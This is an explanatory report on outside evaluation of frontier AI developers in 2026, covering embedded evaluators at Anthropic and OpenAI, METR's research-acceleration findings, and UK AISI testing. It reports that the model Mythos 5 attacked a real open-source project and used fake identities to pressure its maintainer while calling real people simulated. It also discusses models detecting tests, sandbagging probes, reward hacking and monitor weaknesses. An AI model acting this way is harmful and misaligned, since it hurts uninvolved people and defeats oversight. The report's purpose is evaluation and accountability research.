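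METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive in either case, and its practice of keeping the most sensitive material apart probably helped. But an auditor at AAL-3 would handle much more valuable secrets than METR did, and would attract more capable thieves. Working on the company's premises and computers, as METR's staff now do at Anthropic, would be safer for such auditors than taking copies away. The drawback is that the company may be able to watch what they look at and prepare for their next question.

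### From access to evidence

By September 2026, several leading companies had promised to give outside evaluators access to their operations. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure the results are useful. If an evaluator spends a month inside a company and reports no serious problems, a reader cannot tell whether the evaluator fine-tuned the model and tried hard to make it misbehave or only asked it ten questions, or whether the company removed a paragraph from the report.

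The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, lists some of what is missing. Evaluators should have full editorial control and should publish their methods, the access they received, and the terms they agreed to. No frontier company should own them, do other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on what they find. The letter also asks companies to admit several evaluators and let them say where they disagree. Knowing about disagreements would be especially useful to readers, because if two competent teams reach different conclusions from the same material, neither conclusion deserves much confidence.

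*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that when a company denies access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, much as an accountant who cannot see the sales records withholds a clean opinion. It also proposes that findings expire when the facts behind them change, for example when the company gives the model new tools.

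## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until the autumn of 2026, AI companies mostly invited outside evaluators to check one model or one document, and chose what to show them. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic has since given such access to six people from METR. OpenAI has signed agreements with four organizations, but on much more restrictive terms.

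### Reviews by invitation

The older arrangement could work quite well. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the full text, the shortened public version, and a draft critique by Anthropic's own staff, answered questions in writing, and let METR interview key employees. An earlier version of the review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones. After Anthropic revised its report, the final review listed three significant problems and nine minor ones. METR agreed that the risk was low, and judged that Anthropic had cut little from the public version and had good reasons for the cuts.

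But a reviewer who works this way has to know what to ask for, and may start too late to catch a problem. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught such an incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

Access widened during the first half of 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. Even so, METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's latest risk report did not adequately support its claim that there was very little catastrophic risk from the company's models automating research.

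### Anthropic's pledge and its two main evaluators

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the September pledge in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), a newsletter article attacking the pledge, opens by quoting it. Amodei called on every frontier company to give a team of outsiders ongoing, "employee-like" access, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its competitors did. The team would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei named METR as a suitable team and cited a precedent in banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

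Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, on September 18. Accenture's staff will attack Anthropic's newest models to find weaknesses, test their safeguards, and assess their alignment, or how reliably they do what their developers intend. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. For Anthropic, that is an average of at least $200 million a year. By comparison, METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months before August 2026.

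Accenture can supply far more people than any nonprofit evaluator, but it is not a third party in the strict sense, because it buys from the company it checks. Stanciuc reports that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The two firms also sell together. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Any serious fault an Accenture evaluator found in Claude would be in a product that thousands of colleagues were recommending to clients. Anthropic acknowledged part of the problem when it announced the deal, saying that a pooled fund or a government should pay for such work and that it was paying only because neither source of money existed yet.

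Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their conclusions, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasizes, but it can require redactions. METR takes no money from Anthropic. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

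### What METR found in November

METR's first big assessment from inside Anthropic concerned the speed of the company's research. If AI helps a company build better AI, which then helps even more, its models could improve faster than anyone can test or prepare for them. Researchers call the extreme case recursive self-improvement.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on November 5. The work ran from August 12, a month before Amodei's pledge, to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic also showed METR its own estimates of how much AI speeds up its work,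 and forecasts for a future model.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal that a test can score, and may not apply to work that requires taste or judgement. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

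The main published evidence is an index, devised by the research group Epoch AI, that combines many tests of ability into one score. Anthropic keeps its own version. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR made other reasonable choices in the analysis, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

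Including models from all developers brings the figure down from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was and count against the 1.9 figure. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests, which would make Anthropic's progress look smaller beside theirs and support the 1.9 figure.

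METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If progress had doubled from ten points a year to 20 on the same imaginary scale, AI would account for eight of the extra ten. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

Inside access mattered to these results. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with a model called Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The scores of unreleased models make that hard to argue. Mowshowitz also notes that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, so it was not simply confirming its existing beliefs.

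### A factor of two

Anthropic had told the public something slightly different in August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company wrote in its risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

METR read a private version of the report, which was less definite than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

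The difference matters because a twofold speedup is the threshold in Anthropic's own safety framework. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company counts its progress as dramatically accelerated if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is plausibly the cause. The public report's sentence was defensible, but it left out the most important fact about the number, that the company's private estimate was almost at the threshold. A reader of the report would have thought Anthropic was safely below it.

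METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted text, concluded from the published report that Anthropic had crossed it. The same week, Anthropic told prospective investors that it might "imminently" cross it.

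By the time METR published its review, the facts in the August report were nearly four months old. Mowshowitz had already complained in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the one-month gap between the report's cut-off date and its publication was long at the current pace. A warning that outsiders cannot confirm until November gives little advance notice, but the embedded team should be quicker now that it no longer has to wait for a report before asking questions.

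### The evidence that readers cannot see

METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The published report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, and a warning that some of the redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they hide. The analysis of bottlenecks was redacted, so readers cannot check METR's statement that it observed none that would stop research from accelerating further.

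A sceptic who believes the true figure is 1.4 therefore cannot settle the matter by reading the report, because the public evidence is compatible with 1.4 and most of the evidence that persuaded METR to say two is missing. METR also reported that much of the hidden material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both unsure how to put it together. Other scientists would be most useful when the evidence is this ambiguous, but they cannot see it.

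Six weeks earlier, writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Nobody yet knows how to measure the risk of losing control of AI, so an investigator's verdict depends on many judgement calls. If the evidence is public, scientists with no stake in the company can make those calls themselves, competitors can copy safety methods that work, and readers can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra thought METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident had come close to this ideal, but the November report is much further from it.

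Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. If the redacted pages explain how to double the speed of AI research, publishing them could help other companies do the same, leaving everyone less time to prepare. But those pages are also commercially valuable to Anthropic, which decided what to remove.

Redaction has also increased as METR has gained deeper access. In 2025 Anthropic made small cuts to its own report, and METR said that few of them mattered to its assessment. In the report on the four companies in early 2026, METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions was missing beyond what the text noted. By November most of the best evidence was redacted. The subject partly explains this, since the speed of research is closer to a trade secret than the behaviour of a finished model is. Even so, redaction is likely to grow wherever companies give outsiders access to their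 most sensitive work.

One remedy is to let someone outside METR and Anthropic read the full version. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all, and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A second evaluator with the same access could also review the evidence, which would show whether METR's judgement calls were unusual without giving competitors any information.

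### OpenAI's four pilots

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on September 12 to match Anthropic's pledge. On November 16, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which lists four organizations and a narrow subject for each.

Apollo Research has the largest announced team. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six staff members will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the methods their developers use to control them. The team will look for signs that training rewards such behaviour, try to provoke it in tests, search for it in OpenAI's internal use of its models, and check whether someone reading a model's reasoning would notice it.

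METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and software rewards the successes. METR can set its own priorities within that run. It previously tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found weaknesses, and the two organisations expect to repeat the test.

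Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks examining whether OpenAI's alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks. The fourth organization, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says this looks a lot like contract work. That seems right, and the work may well be useful, but advising a company on how to fix its models is a different job from assessing them for the public.

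Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms most clearly. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce can tell the public what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can say whether they affected its conclusions.

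A more serious restriction is that Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but is not allowed to publish any results about it. If the internal model deceived its users in a fifth of tests and the released models almost never did, Transluce's public report would include only the released models' results. The full findings would go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the board of the foundation behind OpenAI, which is better than nobody outside the company's management seeing them.

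An unusual rule in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lets Apollo publish something it hears in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. For example, if an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo might be able to establish this from the system's records. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it also gives OpenAI some control over information that an outsider can get only by being in the building.

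Mowshowitz thinks people should be pleased that OpenAI voluntarily admitted four credible evaluators, but should also say that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, a set of commitments that companies signed in September, and did not mention the pledge. Mowshowitz reads this as a retreat from the stronger promise, though he hopes the pilots will lead to it. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

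Other researchers made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, where staff message each other. Apollo can speak freely only with employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, which would probably deter an employee who wants to raise a concern quietly.

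OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. The access is deeper than outsiders usually get, but much less than Altman promised.

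### How the terms compare with the Forum's conditions

OpenAI is right that no official standard exists, but the AI Evaluator Forum had set out minimum conditions in an open letter two months earlier, on the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI meets all of the conditions.

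| The Forum's condition | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| No other significant business between evaluator and company | METR takes no payment but accepts free use of models; Accenture is a customer and business partner | Transluce takes no payment; Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| Access equal to that of senior staff doing similar work | Employee-like for METR's team | Selected models, records and staff |
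| Redaction only to protect certain interests, and only for a limited time | Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's November report | OpenAI can ask to redact non-public information; Transluce cannot publish results on internal models |
| Openness about the terms of the work | METR could say whether its findings depended on redacted material | Apollo and Transluce can explain how restrictions affected their conclusions |

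The two companies come closest to meeting the last condition. Readers of the November report know that most of the best evidence is missing and can discount its conclusions accordingly. Without the right to disclose that gap, METR might have had to publish a report that looked complete.

These arrangements fall furthest short on redaction. The AI Evaluator Forum would allow redactions only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Most of what Anthropic removed might still have qualified, since "intellectual property" is a broad category. The time limit on redactions would therefore do more good than the list of permitted reasons. Information that would help a competitor today may be common knowledge in a year, and METR could then publish it.

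The Forum also wants evaluators to be able to contact the company's board directly, as Transluce can. The Forum asks for protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. METR has some of that security because it gets money from other sources.

Transluce's chief executive and a member of METR's policy staff signed the letter in a personal capacity. Transluce later accepted terms that fall short of it. This seems reasonable for a six-week trial, especially since Transluce published the terms and plans a fuller assessment in early 2027. If the 2027 agreement has the same restrictions, the trial will mainly have made them normal.

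### Whether METR is independent enough

Gyges answers the question in the article's title with an unqualified no. The article dates from September, before Anthropic announced METR's terms, but most of its objections still apply.

Gyges's most serious concern is that people at METR and Anthropic move in the same social circles. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties would have to step aside. They could not audit people they had lived with or dated, and a similar history between their managers and the client's managers would also matter. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to examine its conflicts of interest and publish the result.

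METR also has indirect financial links to AI companies. It refuses their cash but accepts tokens, the units in which they sell the use of their models, and Gyges points out that tokens are worth money. METR used those from Anthropic mostly to analyse data for the November assessment. Gyges also traces some of METR's past and present funding to Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. The most recent link is $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects the money was always meant for METR but admits to having no proof.

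The best reply is METR's record. It rejected the reasoning in Anthropic's February report, and in November it said that the August report had understated how close the company was to its threshold. People protecting their friends would not have published either finding. But the record is less impressive than it looks, because Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had been warning since September that AI was speeding up AI research. METR's findings contradicted a sentence in a company document but supported his argument. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and some investors would be glad to hear that its models were improving twice as fast. A harder test will come when METR finds something that Anthropic's leaders don't believe and don't want to hear.

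Staffing is a simpler problem. METR told the press it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. The November assessment took about six person-months and answered one question fairly well. Amodei's pledge would have evaluators verify all of the company's safety commitments, report incidents and examine its training, which six people cannot do. Accenture could provide enough people, but its commercial ties, which METR lacks, make it too close to Anthropic.

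Gyges's last objection is that METR's access is a favour. Anthropic can ask METR to leave if it becomes troublesome, and METR's staff know this. A sudden expulsion is unlikely, because Anthropic's pledge was public and journalists would ask why METR had gone. But this publicity does much less to stop access from narrowing gradually, as interviews take longer to arrange and certain files stop being available. The best protection against that is the right Transluce negotiated to publish a list of what it requested and what the company refused, and METR should have it at Anthropic too.

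METR would probably accept some of this criticism. It has said before that it did not claim to have audited anybody or to be providing meaningful oversight. Amodei made the larger claim in his comparison with bank supervisors.

### The comparison with bank examiners

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, keeps teams of examiners at the largest ones year-round. These examiners are comparable to METR's staff at Anthropic in that both read internal records, question employees, and learn how the organization works in practice. A resident examiner can notice that a risk manager has stopped attending meetings, which would not appear in an annual report.

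The comparison with bank examiners fails because METR has no authority to order Anthropic to do anything. The law requires a bank to admit its examiners and show them its books. If they find unsafe practices, their agency can order the bank to stop, fine it, or remove its managers. Gyges writes that bank regulators send people to prison, but this overstates their power, since they have to refer suspected crimes to prosecutors.

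Rules also protect examiners' independence. The government pays their salaries, using compulsory fees from the banks. Examiners may not own shares in the banks they supervise, and a lead examiner must wait a year before taking a job at one. These rules remove the most obvious rewards for leniency, but examiners and bankers may still be friends, and critics have long accused supervisors of growing too close to the banks.

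METR is more open than bank examiners, whose reports are confidential. But examiners can act on their findings without publishing them, so confidentiality does not reduce their influence over a bank. METR has no power except to publish, so when Anthropic redacts METR's evidence, it weakens METR's influence over the company.

Legal powers do not guarantee good supervision either. JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion in 2012 on trades its London office made, although dozens of federal examiners were working at the bank. A Senate investigation found that the bank had withheld information from the examiners and that the examiners had not followed up on warning signs. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors at the Federal Reserve. The supervisors had identified many of the bank's weaknesses but did not use their authority in time to make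 the bank correct them.

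## Testing by the UK AI Security Institute, and what tests can show

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organization inside the government's science and technology department, examines frontier models but lacks a bank examiner's legal powers. Ministers launched it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, to test advanced models before and after release, according to UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*. Taxpayers fund it, so it does not lose a client when it writes a harsh report. But it relies on companies to give it access to their models, and it cannot delay a release. It does not aim to declare any system safe.

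### From a risk to a report

The institute's work on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how a pre-release test works. Testers first choose a risk, in this case that the model would attack real computers when asked only to solve a hacking exercise. Several companies' models had done this during tests in the summer of 2026. The institute tested GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyberattack filters switched off to see what the model would attempt if nothing stopped it.

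The testers then used software to write 100 hacking exercises, each with a permitted target, and told GPT-6 Astra that its earlier attempts had failed. Another model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, simulated the network by making up a realistic response to each command. The testers ran every exercise three times, since a model may act differently on each attempt. Opus 5 also sorted the transcripts by how far GPT-6 Astra had gone against outsiders, from looking into somebody else's software project to trying to deliver malicious code to it.

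In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (September 2026), UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, compared with 7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. (A supply-chain attack reaches its victim through software the victim trusts.) OpenAI could fairly point out that a competitor's model helped design the test and grade the results. Having a second company's model grade some of the transcripts would show whether that made a difference.

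### The July 2026 incident

The institute ran this test as a simulation because an earlier one had gone wrong. UK AISI's August 4 *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which seven models made 122 attempts to find a protected piece of data on simulated networks. The testers had deliberately given the models access to the live internet, partly to let them download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters. Evaluators who wanted to measure a model's full ability commonly did both. The public cannot get the models in that form.

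In ten runs, the model acted against real people and organizations outside the exercise. Nine involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which made 43 attempts, and the tenth involved GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press its maintainer, the person who approves changes, into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were alert.

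This activity lasted from July 25 to July 28. On the last morning, the institute's general security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network, and staff stopped every run within an hour. Nobody had been watching the test itself as it ran. Mythos 5 had used the internet connection the testers gave it, and had not broken out of its sandbox, the sealed environment in which it was working.

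Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone or specifically told it not to. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the exercise appear to have no permitted solution. The faulty prompt only partly excuses the model's behavior, which also occurred in some runs where the model had the instructions it needed.

### The replays

Mythos 5 had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. If there was good reason to treat them that way, the incident would reveal more about the test than about the model. On October 23 the institute and Anthropic each published an analysis.

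In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) went back, for the institute, to the moment just before the model submitted the malicious code. When a long task fills a model's working memory, the model continues from a written summary of what it has done. The researchers inserted as many as 16 statements into that summary. These statements indicated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was live. The researchers then let the model continue in a simulation. Separately, they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

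With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. With all 16, it still continued the attack, or prepared to, in each of 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section saying "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 runs. They note that a tester would normally put such an order in the instructions, not in a summary, so the model may have given it less weight. Five other models also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. For three of the five, this gap between answers and actions mostly disappeared when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

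The model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were poor. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers keep in their projects. In 12%, it treated the year 2026 as a sign that its surroundings were artificial. All the invalid reasons the researchers catalogued favoured continuing the attack, which the researchers called "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training had rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but could not establish this without detailed information about the training. Anthropic has that information, which is an argument for giving investigators access to training records after a serious incident.

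Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same account of the test conditions and the nine runs. According to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026), Anthropic considered the conduct severe and did not play it down. The institute would look better if the model were mostly to blame, and Anthropic would look better if the test were. But a few researchers at each organization could read the unredacted transcripts, which made it harder for either to give a self-serving account. The institute is also giving the transcripts to METR for an independent review.

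### What a tester owes to strangers

A careless financial audit can mislead investors, but a capable AI agent can attack people during a test, and the maintainer in July had never agreed to take part in one. Testers therefore need to contain a model as if it might misbehave, even when they expect it to behave well. The institute now requires its staff to justify internet access for a test instead of allowing it by default. It is also adding checks that each task has a permitted solution, and monitoring that can block an action during a test.

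A tester also has to reassess risks as models improve. UK AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier, weaker models, and admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough. It acted better after the discovery, when it helped GitHub, which hosts the project, remove what the model had left behind and notify the users the model had contacted. It published its report within a week.

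Developers are also starting to shape how outsiders test their models. After incidents in its own evaluations, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had developed practices for third-party evaluators. A company that gives outsiders access to a dangerous model has good reason to ask how they will contain it. But developers who write the rules could also use them to block tests they don't want.

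Containment makes tests less realistic. In 89% of its simulated runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that the results of its commands were fabricated, which was true. It might behave differently on a real network. For some tests, a connection that let a model download tools but not send anything out might be a reasonable compromise, though attackers can sometimes disguise outgoing data as a download request.

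### Why a good result is weak evidence

Järviniemi and colleagues ran the same 100 simulated exercises on eight models:

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason the model gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
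| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Two models scored zero for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong, while GPT-5.5 mostly found it too difficult. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's inclinations might attack, and OpenAI's next two models in the table did so at successively higher rates.

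Even an accurate count of zero does not rule out rare failures. If a model does something in 1% of runs, there is about a 5% chance that it will never do it in 300 runs. If a company gave that model 100,000 similar tasks, the model would do it about 1,000 times. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, but hacking exercises resemble only a small part of it.

The score also depends on the harness, the software that gives the model tools, keeps its notes and lets it retry failed steps. A model that never finishes a long task with a simple harness may finish it with a good one, as OpenAI explained in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Performance also rose by up to 59% when the institute let models use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million on its simulated networks. It was still rising at the limit, so the result is a lower bound on the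 models' ability. A low success rate can also be misleading, since an attacker can keep trying. If an attempt costs $100 and one in 50 succeeds, a successful attack costs about $5,000.

Other errors make a model look more capable than it is. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After reviewers disqualified the successes in which the model had exploited a flaw in the test, the estimate fell to about six hours. OpenAI correctly warns that a test can also exaggerate a danger by giving the attacker an unrealistic budget, though this is the mistake a developer has most reason to worry about.

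Good behaviour is especially hard to interpret when a model may suspect it is being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but Anthropic's newer and better-behaved models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models had become safer or better at noticing tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree on this point.

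Apollo Research had a similar problem when it gave GPT-5.5 a reason to fail a test on purpose, by suggesting that a high score might stop the model's release. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, but in 52% of those runs its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none of the runs without the suggestion.

A bad result in a test is much more informative than a good one, even if the model was careless because it believed nothing was real. Models can believe the same thing in real situations. The July incident is strong evidence of this, because Mythos 5 said its target was simulated when the target was a real person. OpenAI has also found models reasoning that they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its real internal traffic. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend taking bad behaviour seriously even when the model says its surroundings are fake.

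Tests before release are also short. Anthropic held a 24-hour review of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, before its staff began using it widely as an agent. The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, which recommends relying more on gradual release and continued monitoring.

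There is no agreed threshold for these results, so the developer decides whether 32% is too high or 1% is acceptable, and what to do about it.

### Evidence before verification

Ajeya Cotra concludes from this lack of settled methods that much of the talk about verifying and auditing AI companies is premature. Verification requires a claim precise enough to be false. Cotra argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague for that, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Cotra therefore thinks outsiders should begin by producing evidence. They would form their own hypotheses about how a model might be dangerous, look for ways to test them, and publish what they find. Common standards could come later, once companies and scientists shared an understanding of the risk and of which precautions work.

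The July incident fits this argument well. Nobody discovered the behaviour by checking one of Anthropic's claims. The replays then produced detailed evidence, including the edited summaries and the reasoning the researchers judged invalid, so readers who think the researchers judged the model too harshly can examine the examples themselves.

Cotra does not expect investigators to publish everything. METR described its methods for investigating the attack on Hugging Face but did not share its prompts. Auditors can already confirm simple facts, such as which tests a company ran.

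### Who should have to prove what

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, think that evaluators do more harm than good. They argue that testing assumes a company may go ahead until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous, which puts the burden of proof on the public. In their view, when leading experts warn that a technology could cause human extinction, its developers should have to prove that it will not. Evaluators cannot supply that proof and do not claim to, but their presence may make the public feel that somebody is managing the risk. The campaigners also argue that testing draws money and talent away from campaigning for laws that would make the results binding.

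Defenders of evaluation reply that evaluators did not put the burden there. In most countries a company may sell a new product unless a law forbids it, so anyone who wants a restriction has to persuade legislators first, and test results help. A law that restricts AI will also need people who know how to test it. The defenders cite American drug regulation, which grew stricter in stages. Since 1938 manufacturers have had to submit evidence that a new drug is safe before selling it, and since 1962 they have also had to submit evidence that it works.

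The comparison with drugs supports both sides. A government can move the burden of proof to the manufacturer, but drug companies can meet that burden because clinical trials measure safety fairly reliably. AI developers have no equivalent. If a good test result is weak evidence of safety, an honest regulator would have to refuse most applications under a law that required developers to prove a frontier model was safe. Many of the campaigners would welcome that. A legislature that wanted a less drastic rule could require developers to publish their full argument that a model is safe enough, and pay evaluators to look for flaws in it. It would still have to decide what happens when the evaluators find no flaws but remain unconvinced.

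## What companies did after outsiders reported problems

An evaluator who finds a dangerous flaw in a model usually cannot repair it, so the benefit of finding it depends on what the company does next. For *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard University's Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues searched for public evidence of what companies had done. They found no adequate public response for 86% of the findings that posed a significant risk. That is a poor record of public accountability, though companies may have repaired some of these flaws without saying so publicly.

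### How the researchers reached 86%

The researchers collected 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. Because one report can contain several results, they counted distinct findings and then narrowed them down:

| Group | Number | Compared with the group above |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 449 | |
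| Distinct findings | 1,120 | About 2.5 per report |
| Adverse findings that the researchers could track | 211 | 19% |
| Of these, findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 | 85% |
| Of these, findings without an adequate public response | 154 | 86% |

Each of the 211 findings had to rest on evidence and reflect badly on a model or developer that the researchers could identify. A report that said only that "several leading chatbots" gave dangerous advice would not qualify, because nobody would know which company's response to look for. Each finding also had to concern a credible safety hazard of the kind described in AI companies' own published safety frameworks. Companies therefore cannot easily dismiss the findings as outsiders' worries, but the study may miss dangers that no framework mentions.

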